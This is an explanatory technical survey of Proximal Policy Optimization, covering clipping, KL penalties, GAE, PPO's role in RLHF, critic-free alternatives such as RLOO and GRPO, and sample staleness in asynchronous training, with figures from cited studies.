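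*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model that has two states, $x$ and $y$. The last layer of the network receives a single number for each state. Suppose the numbers are 1 for $x$ and 3 for $y$, and the probability of an action is $1/(1+e^{-w})$ in $x$ and $1/(1+e^{-3w})$ in $y$, where $w$ is a shared weight that starts at 0. The action starts with a probability of 0.5 and has a positive advantage in both states. As $w$ rises, the action first reaches its ceiling of 0.6 in $y$, and the samples from $y$ stop contributing. But the samples from $x$ keep raising $w$ until the action reaches 0.6 there too. By then, its probability in $y$ is 0.77, a ratio of 1.54.

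Even a ratio inside the interval does not guarantee that the new policy is close to the old one, because the ratio covers only the sampled token. Suppose the sampled token is "Canberra", and its probability stays at 0.6 while "Sydney" falls from 0.3 to almost 0 and "Melbourne" rises from 0.1 to almost 0.4. The ratio for "Canberra" is still 1, but the total variation is about 0.3, and the KL divergence grows without limit as the probability of "Sydney" approaches 0. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three possible actions.

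The ratios are more informative when averaged. Xie and colleagues note that the expected total variation between the old and new policies is half the expected value of $|r_t - 1|$ under the old policy. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the expected total variation could not exceed 0.1. Clipping therefore targets a sensible quantity, but in practice many ratios leave the interval.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task, and on three of the tasks over 30% of all ratios ended up outside the clipping interval. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48 on Ant, a four-legged robot, although $\epsilon$ was 0.1 and the learning rate decayed to zero. The range widened with more epochs per batch.

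Engstrom and colleagues also found that on Humanoid, a simulated human body, the maximum ratio consistently exceeded the limit, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Both can happen if the probabilities of a minority of actions change a lot while the average change is small.

### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty. It maximises

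$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

and adapts the coefficient $\beta$ to the size of the last update. If the measured KL divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, $\beta$ doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. Unlike the reference-model penalty in RLHF, this one measures distance from the policy that generated the batch.

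"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the clipped objective with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and one million timesteps per run. It rescaled each task's scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, then averaged them over all 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Average score at each setting |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
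| Clipping | 0.76 ($\epsilon = 0.1$), 0.82 ($\epsilon = 0.2$), 0.70 ($\epsilon = 0.3$) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (target 0.01), 0.71 (target 0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 ($\beta = 0.3$), 0.71 ($\beta = 1$), 0.72 ($\beta = 3$), 0.69 ($\beta = 10$) |

Every kind of limit scored far better than no limit, and the differences among the limits were smaller. The average of −0.39 without a limit is not typical of all seven tasks. It is negative because of one task, HalfCheetah, where training produced a policy much worse than the random one it started from.

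The advantage of clipping over a KL penalty is much less certain. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, while changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12. Three seeds per task are also few for such a small difference. Schulman and colleagues tuned only the clip and penalty settings, so they did not tune the learning rate for the version without a limit.

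### Implementation details and the learning rate

Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO without clipping but with the other techniques in its standard code. They had noticed nine that the 2017 paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, including scaling the rewards, normalising the observations, reducing the learning rate over time, initialising the network in a particular way and capping the size of the gradient. Any policy-gradient method can use these techniques, but the TRPO code that researchers compared with PPO did not have them.

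The team tested four of the techniques in all 16 combinations on two robot tasks. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and the initialisation each had a significant effect, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. They then trained at least 80 agents for each of the following averages:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra techniques | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
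| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra techniques | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the implementation techniques to TRPO closed most of its gap to PPO on two tasks and put it well ahead of PPO on the third. Most of PPO's reported gain over TRPO on these tasks therefore came from those techniques rather than from the algorithm itself.

The evidence against clipping itself is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary for high performance, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap on Hopper and Humanoid. But on Walker2d, the unclipped version scored 13% lower, and the intervals do not overlap. The unclipped version also had a tuning advantage, because the team searched for its best combination of extra techniques but used the standard combination for PPO.

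Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, calling clipping "critical and indispensable". When they removed it, or loosened it to $\epsilon = 0.6$, performance fluctuated widely and training failed on all the robot tasks.

Different learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues' search chose policy learning rates for the unclipped version that were five to eight times lower than PPO's. Wang and colleagues list a rate of 0.0003 for their robot experiments, at least four times higher than any the search chose for unclipped training. If their unclipped runs also used this rate, that would help explain why they failed. Small steps keep the policy close to its previous version without clipping, and clipping makes larger steps usable. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search also chose lower rates for the clipped version without the extra techniques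 than for full PPO, though not as low as for the unclipped version.

The distinction between clipping and "implementation details" is also less clear than it appears, because a learning-rate schedule and a cap on the gradient both limit how far the policy moves. When they improve PPO, it may be partly by limiting the update, an effect usually credited to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues saw this effect when they measured the KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid. The divergence grew during training with clipping alone, but when the extra techniques were added, it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

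### When the network's representation collapses

Moalla and colleagues studied a failure that clipping did not prevent, even with standard settings. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four robot tasks and tracked the policy network's feature rank, which measures how many independent dimensions the last hidden layer uses to describe the states. The rank declined in five of the six games. More epochs per batch made it decline faster, and in three games and three robot tasks both the rank and the policy's performance eventually collapsed.

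After a collapse, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the policy gave almost the same probabilities in every state. It also could not recover, because the network had lost much of its ability to learn new outputs. In the main example, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed, so the critic was not the cause.

Clipping gives so little protection here for the same reason as in the toy model with a shared weight. As the network's representations of different states become more alike, so do their gradients, and samples from one state push the probabilities in another past the clipping limit. Around the collapse, the ratios below $1-\epsilon$ became extremely low. At points in training far from a collapse, representation quality did not correlate significantly with how far the ratios fell below this limit.

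Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes to the network's internal features during each update. Performance no longer collapsed on the two games where they report this result in detail, and the ratios strayed less. This supports their explanation, but the networks were small and had no normalisation layers, and none were Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It is still unknown whether large pretrained models fail in the same way.

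### Clipping compared with other limits

Sun and colleagues replaced clipping with early stopping. After each epoch, their method computes the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over the batch and moves on to new samples if that average exceeds a threshold. They report that this method consistently outperformed PPO on high-dimensional control tasks. Unlike clipping, early stopping halts the updates from every sample at once, so updates from one sample cannot keep changing another sample's ratio.

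Wang and colleagues' method, Truly PPO, keeps the idea of clipping but adds a KL penalty that pushes the policy back once it has left the trust region and the sampled action's term has improved. Compared with PPO, it raised the average reward from 3,276 to 4,085 on Walker2d and from 2,849 to 3,264 on Hopper, but did slightly worse on Swimmer. A stronger limit usually helped in their experiments, which is further evidence that limiting the update matters and that clipping limits it imperfectly.

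The limit that clipping puts on an update is not always the best one. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) trained 38,400 agents to tune a PPO baseline, then multiplied the total weight change from each batch by a constant. A constant other than 1 improved performance by 5% to 10% on two of three groups of tasks.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) showed that the clipped gradient exactly equals the gradient of a KL-style penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until clipping acts, then jumps to $-r_t\hat{A}_t$, the value that cancels the sample's gradient. On five robot tasks, the two versions had indistinguishable training curves, as the algebra implies. Clipping still differs from an ordinary KL penalty, whose coefficient is always positive, because the per-sample coefficient is negative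 for a good token that has become too likely.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 also treat clipping as one of several controls. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* points out that clipping can bias the gradient because it removes the contributions of some samples but not others. The analysis relies on KL-based early stopping to keep most ratios near 1, which also limits this bias. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that KL regularisation alone controls the ratios for a simple class of policies. It adds clipping because this result may not hold for more complex networks, but notes that the benefits of clipping "are not well understood theoretically".

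How much clipping matters probably depends on the number of steps per batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) found that removing clipping was harmful, most of all with several epochs per batch. This is consistent with how clipping works, since it cannot act on the first step and has a larger effect as the ratios drift. Clipping makes it safer to take many steps at a high learning rate, which contributes to PPO's stability on the robot tasks. When training takes only a few small steps on each batch, as it often does for language models, the learning rate and the fresh samples should account for more of the stability and clipping for less.

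## PPO inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it took eight small gradient steps on each batch of responses, far fewer than PPO takes in the robot experiments. If fresh samples and small steps account for most of PPO's stability with language models, developers should be able to remove some of its other parts without harm. They have tried removing both clipping and the critic, and the critic has the larger effect, with both benefits and drawbacks.

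### One round of training

Ouyang and colleagues published most of InstructGPT's settings, so it makes a good example. Each round of its reinforcement learning stage went as follows:

1. The current policy generated 512 responses of at most 1,000 tokens each.
2. The reward model gave each complete response a single score.
3. The software compared each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, and subtracted a penalty for the difference.
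4. The critic predicted the value of every partial response, and the software combined these predictions with the rewards to estimate each token's advantage.
5. The software split the batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses and took one gradient step on each. Each step updated both the policy and the critic.

The policy then generated a new batch. The whole run used 256,000 responses over 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in gradients from next-token prediction on pretraining text, because PPO alone lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks.

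For the penalty, write $u_t$ for the reward of the $t$-th token. Every token earns

$$u_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the last token also earns the reward model's score. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token earns $-0.02 \times \log 2 \approx -0.014$. A token that has become less likely earns a small bonus instead. But the policy mostly samples tokens that have become more likely, and averaged over its own samples, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

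The critic is usually a separate network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project, used one network for both the policy and the critic. The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), separated them so that the critic's updates could not damage the pretrained policy early in training. Separate networks earned clearly higher rewards in the follow-up's comparison, but they take more memory. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO has to load up to four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

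### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO normally estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2015. GAE uses the critic's prediction $V$ before and after each token:

$$\delta_t = u_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, numbered from 0, and $V$ is 0 once the response has ended. $\delta_t$ is the reward for token $t$ plus the change in predicted return after that token. GAE adds up the $\delta$ values from token $t$ onwards, giving later ones less weight. RLHF sets $\gamma = 1$, so the weights depend only on $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1.

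At $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions for all later states cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, which cannot bias the policy gradient.

Suppose that in the Australian example the critic is right about every state except "It", which it values at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Leaving out the penalty, the estimated advantage of "It" depends on $\lambda$ and on how the response ends:

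| $\lambda$ | Response ends in "Canberra" (60%) | Response ends in "Sydney" (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The true advantage is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, every sample makes "It" less likely, and collecting more data does not help. With $\lambda = 1$, the average is correct, but individual estimates are far from it. The common setting of 0.95 removes a little of this noise and adds a little bias. If the critic were exact, $\lambda = 0$ would give the correct 0.2 every time, so a more accurate critic allows a lower $\lambda$.

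### The reference-model penalty and the clip

Two parts of the round restrain the policy, and people often confuse them.

| | Reference-model penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The frozen model from before reinforcement learning | The policy that generated the current batch |
| Acts through | The reward | The policy's training objective |
| Restrains | Drift over the whole run | Movement within one round |
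| InstructGPT's setting | $\beta = 0.02$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |

The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's text similar to the reward model's training data, because the reward model is reliable only on such text. Ziegler and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and, in their story-continuation tasks, coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues also use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. None of these reasons concerns the reliability of a single update.

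The penalty could do little to restrain the policy within a single update, because the software computes it before the gradient steps begin and does not recompute it as the policy moves. In the first round the penalty is zero, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

Clipping does not keep the policy near the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 from its supervised starting model, measured over whole summaries. A typical summary was therefore about 66 million times as likely under the trained policy as under the original. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ controls this distance much more directly. In runs with the same starting model and reward model, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the final divergence from 3.8 to 19.

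Developers can also use only clipping or only the penalty. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) kept clipping but set the penalty to zero, because their reward came from checking answers to maths problems and was harder to exploit than a reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping and kept the penalty.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "adaptive". The adaptive KL penalty in the original PPO paper (2017) measured distance from the policy that generated the batch. Ziegler and colleagues adapted the reference-model penalty in a similar way, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model. Their controller raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when below, by at most 2% at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced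 Policy Alignment* (2023) describes subtracting the reference-model penalty from the reward as one of PPO's innovations and cites the 2017 paper for adapting the penalty to the distance from the initial model, but the 2017 paper contains no such penalty. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most recent implementations have gone back to a fixed coefficient. Its experiments used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit and so allow a weaker penalty.

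### How PPO became the default

OpenAI's three early papers on RLHF used PPO with these settings:

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Responses in the run | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 512 or 256 | 512 |
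| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | Software default | Not listed | 0.2 |
| Reference penalty $\beta$ | 0.03, 0.1 or adaptive | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Samples become staler with each gradient step, so the number of passes over a batch does not alone determine how stale they get. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch with one gradient step per pass, for a total of four steps. InstructGPT's training made one pass but took eight steps, so the policy had already changed seven times by the time it reached the last minibatch. Clipping could therefore act on every step after the first.

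The method sections of these papers do not argue for PPO over other reinforcement learning algorithms. Ziegler and colleagues say they use reinforcement learning because many language tasks have no good training examples and no formula for scoring an answer, only human judgement. They then name PPO as the algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues follow Stiennon and colleagues in using PPO.

PPO suits the task in two ways. It can start from a pretrained policy, as it did in all three projects. It also needs only a score for each response, so no gradient has to pass through the reward model or the sampling of tokens. But every policy-gradient method has both properties, so they cannot explain why the projects chose PPO in particular.

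A better argument for PPO would be that it tolerates rough tuning, for which the papers contain some indirect evidence. Ziegler and colleagues left most settings at their defaults. Stiennon and colleagues chose their learning rates, 0.000015 and 0.000007, after "small amounts of experimentation". *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that its PPO runs were quite robust to large differences in the range of the reward model's scores. However, Ahmadian and colleagues describe PPO as sensitive to its settings and hard for non-specialists to get working.

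Habit probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI had developed PPO and already had working code for it, and the three papers share several authors. Ahmadian and colleagues say that PPO's use in the founding papers of RLHF cemented its popularity. PPO may still have been a good choice, but its popularity is weak evidence that training language models requires all of its parts.

### Removing PPO's parts

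Ahmadian and colleagues also tested those parts on models of about 7 billion parameters. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average for every combination of model and dataset. When they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic of a Llama model, the reward curve barely changed. They conclude that the policy changes slowly enough between batches for training to be nearly on-policy.

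Changing $\lambda$ had a clearer effect. They compared values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1, where the critic is only a baseline. This fits their view that noise is a minor problem for pretrained models, so reducing it is not worth the bias that a lower $\lambda$ adds.

They then compared PPO with simpler relatives of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. It still works token by token and uses a learned baseline. "REINFORCE with baseline" treats the whole response as one action and subtracts the average of past rewards, so it needs no critic. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, instead compares several responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged the outputs against human-written summaries or the preferred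 responses in the dialogue data:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Switching from tokens to whole responses (second row to third) added at most 3 points, while switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient added up to 20. Removing clipping alone had made little difference, so the higher $\lambda$ probably accounts for most of the larger gain. If so, PPO's weakness in these experiments was its reliance on the critic's predictions.

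The PPO baseline may also have been unusually poor. On dialogue with Llama, its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four responses. Such short answers probably mean the run went wrong, so the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO on that task may overstate the advantage of simpler methods. Ahmadian and colleagues also used a language model as the judge and did not check its preferences against people's. But PPO came last among these methods on the other two tasks as well.

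### Replacing the critic with other responses

RLOO comes from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling. For each prompt, the policy generates $k$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Every token in the response receives this advantage. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has −1/3. The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so it is independent of that response and does not bias the gradient. The average reward of the other responses also estimates the value of the prompt under the current policy, which a critic would have to learn. This estimate cannot go out of date.

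RLOO requires extra sampling, though a few responses per prompt seem to be enough. Averaged over the three tasks, its win rate was 61.3% with two responses and 61.9% with four.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses a similar baseline. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

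$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}.$$

The numerator of GRPO's advantage is RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(k-1)/k$, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the successful response an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, it gives the successful responses 1 and the others −1. A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one. If all the responses earn the same reward, neither method learns from the prompt.

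GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping and drops only the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues' version of RLOO drops all three. Both methods replace the critic's token-level credit estimates with a comparison between whole responses.

### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, think that giving up token-level credit is a mistake. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Ordinary PPO failed almost at once, with responses becoming much shorter and less accurate. The reward did not depend on length, so the cause had to lie in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues blame the critic, for two reasons.

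RLHF developers commonly copy the critic's initial weights from the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But a reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A critic with these weights predicts higher values as the text gets closer to completion, even if the chance of a correct answer has not changed, so each new token appears to be an improvement. GAE adds up these false improvements from each token onward, so it credits early tokens with more of them than late ones. Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern and argue that it pushes the model towards short responses.

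The remedy is to train the critic before updating the policy. The critic learns to predict the actual final rewards of responses generated by the frozen policy. After this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. In one comparison, 100 steps of pretraining worked better than 50 or 150.

The other problem is reward decay. PPO usually trains the critic on targets computed with the same $\lambda$ as the advantages, so the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^n$ in the target for a token $n$ steps earlier. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is about 0.09 at the beginning of a 48-token summary, 0.006 after 100 tokens and $5 \times 10^{-23}$ after 1,000. The rest of the target is bootstrapped from the critic's own predictions, mostly for the next 20 tokens or so. On a long response, the final reward therefore takes many updates to affect the critic's predictions for early tokens. This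 is why a $\lambda$ that was harmless for short summaries can fail on long reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by using separate values of $\lambda$. The critic gets $\lambda = 1$, so it learns directly from the final reward, while the policy keeps a value just below 1 to reduce noise. With both changes, they call the method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition:

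| Method | AIME accuracy, 8,000-token limit | AIME accuracy, 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO with $\lambda = 1$ for policy and critic | 29.4% | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares runs with different length limits. At the same limit, VC-PPO still raised accuracy greatly, from 5.6% to 41.9%. Its lead over GRPO is less certain. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point difference at the longer limit is about three problems. GRPO was slightly ahead on science questions at that limit, 49.4% to 48.8%, and the two were nearly equal on programming problems.

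The experiments also do not isolate the effect of reward decay. Yuan and colleagues label the third row as VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$, and its maths and science scores are identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. The row therefore seems to test the effect of raising the policy's $\lambda$ to 1. They do not report a run that pretrains the critic and then leaves the critic's $\lambda$ at 0.95, which would test reward decay.

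The same comparison appears to contradict Ahmadian and colleagues, who found $\lambda = 1$ best for the policy. Yuan and colleagues got 29.4% with $\lambda = 1$, 41.9% with 0.99, 41.3% with 0.95 and 34.3% with 0.9. The quality of the critic could explain the difference. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the critic's predictions, which helps if pretraining has made them accurate and hurts if they are poor. Long responses also add noise to the policy gradient, which a lower $\lambda$ reduces. The very short answers in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run are the same symptom, but nobody has shown that a poor critic caused them.

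In both studies, PPO did badly even though it trained on fresh samples and could clip its updates. Neither safeguard protects against wrong advantage estimates, because a biased critic can push the policy in the same direction on every batch.

### Current practice

Developers of open-weight models have moved towards methods without a critic. DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model, which did much to popularise long reasoning in 2025. Lambert cites two related methods from later that year, DAPO and group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO); the latter changes how the probability ratio works. Some language-model research has replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of ranked responses.

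PPO with a critic is still used. Yuan and colleagues report that ByteDance also used VC-PPO on an internal model, which scored 74 on AIME. Closed laboratories seldom disclose their algorithms, though OpenAI's detailed account of InstructGPT is an exception, so it is unclear how much of today's frontier training still uses PPO in its original form.

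## How recent the training samples must be

In their RLHF experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping made almost no difference because the policy changed so little between batches. Their samples were at most a few updates old. Many developers now train language models on older samples because waiting for fresh ones leaves expensive hardware idle. Some runs that are stable with fresh samples collapse with older ones.

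### Where staleness comes from

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, which makes its samples a few updates stale, and sampling in parallel with training can add much longer delays. In synchronous training, sampling and training take turns, so the whole system waits for the longest response in each batch, which can be far longer than the others. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some processors generate responses continuously while others train on the finished ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on six processors, a training step took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training.

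The policy keeps changing while a response is being written and while the finished response waits in a queue. Write $v_t$ for the policy version that generated token $t$, $c$ for the version in training when the response was finished, and $j$ for the version that trains on it. The average staleness of a response of $T$ tokens is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (j - v_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (c - v_t) + (j - c).$$

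Li and colleagues call the two terms on the right generation staleness and waiting staleness. Suppose version 10 of the model generates the first half of a response and version 12 generates the second half. The response is complete at version 13, and version 17 is trained on it. Its generation staleness is 2 and its waiting staleness is 4.

Even a new sample is slightly off-policy, because the sampling software is optimised for speed and rounds numbers differently from the training software. This training-inference mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

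Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, separate this effect from true staleness. If $\pi$ stands for probabilities from the training software and $\mu$ for those from the sampling software, then for each token

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first term on the right comes from updates to the policy. The second is the mismatch, which remains even if the policy has not changed. Rollout routing replay can reduce the mismatch by recording which experts processed each token during sampling and using the same ones in training. In GRPO runs with a delay of one step, it lowered the average log-probability difference at the end of training from 0.0103 to 0.0058, so expert routing may have caused nearly half of the difference. With GSPO, the difference fell only from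 0.0097 to 0.0091.

### Importance weighting and effective sample size

The standard correction for old samples is importance weighting, which counts each response in proportion to how much more likely it has become. The weight of a response $y$ is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \prod_t r_t.$$

In the Australian example, samples from an earlier version of the model made "It" look like a bad start, because that version followed it with "Canberra" only 10% of the time, while the current model does so 60% of the time. With full weights, each "It is Canberra" counts 6 times and each "It is Sydney" about 0.44 times. The average reward after "It" is $0.1 \times 6 \times 1 = 0.6$, which is correct for the current model.

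The price is high variance for long responses, since a ratio of 1.01 at each of 500 tokens multiplies to a weight of about 145, while a ratio of 0.99 at each gives 0.007. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would be about as informative as the $B$ weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single response has all the weight, to $B$, when all the weights are equal. If one response in a batch of 512 has a weight of 145 and the others have a weight of 1, it is only 20. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variance of the gradient is then roughly what 20 fresh samples would give, provided the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients. Even in the three-token Australian example, 100 old samples are worth about 42 fresh ones.

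A rough model shows how quickly length makes this worse. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the weights average to 1. For a normal distribution, the effective sample size in a large batch is about $e^{-T\sigma^2}$ of the actual size. With $\sigma = 0.05$, so that most ratios are within 5% of 1, this gives:

| Tokens per response | Effective share of the batch |
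|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 500 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |

PPO avoids this problem by weighting each token only by its own ratio. In the 500-token case, every token gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 145. The variance is far lower, but the result is biased because the old policy still determines which states appear in the samples and what follows them.

Other methods fall between these extremes and reduce variance but add some bias. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, so a response with a weight of 145 might get a weight of only 8. Masked importance sampling discards tokens or responses with extreme weights. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 for the same response.

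### OpenAI Five

OpenAI tested the effect of stale data on PPO while developing OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, in 2018 and 2019. At first, the samplers sent only complete games to the optimiser, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). The data could arrive several hours late, after thousands of gradient steps, and the gradients computed from it were "often useless or destructive". The team then changed the samplers to send about 30 seconds of play at a time.

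The team published a new version of the network every 32 gradient steps and measured staleness in versions. Adding about 8 versions of staleness, or 256 gradient steps, slowed training significantly. That much staleness amounted to only a few minutes of a ten-month project. In the final system, the team aimed for a staleness of 0 to 1 version.

A separate experiment varied sample reuse, the average number of times the optimiser trained on each sample. Using each sample 2 or 3 times could halve the speed of learning, and using it 8 times could prevent the network from ever learning to play competently. The final system used each sample about once.

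Berner and colleagues measured speed by the number of versions needed to reach a given skill level. When each sample is used twice, each version trains on half as many new samples. Training this way took twice as many versions, so it needed about the same number of new samples and the reuse gained almost nothing. They suggest overfitting to the reused data as a possible cause.

These tests covered only roughly the first week of training, at an eighth of the scale of a later full run, and the network started from random weights. PPO commonly makes ten passes over each batch in robot experiments, so the limit on reuse depends on the task. A pretrained language model with a tiny learning rate may also change much less in 256 steps than OpenAI Five did.

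### Asynchronous training for language models

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the age of the samples used to train Pythia models on summarisation. They compared PPO, RLOO and online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which ranks the model's own recent responses and trains on the resulting pairs. Performance fell as the samples became more off-policy. Old samples reduced performance least with online DPO, and less in larger policies than in smaller ones.

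With short delays, asynchronous training saved time and did not appear to reduce performance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions about 40% faster and matched the synchronous run's final performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model trained about 70% faster with the same accuracy. These runs relied on short delays and a robust loss rather than full importance weighting.

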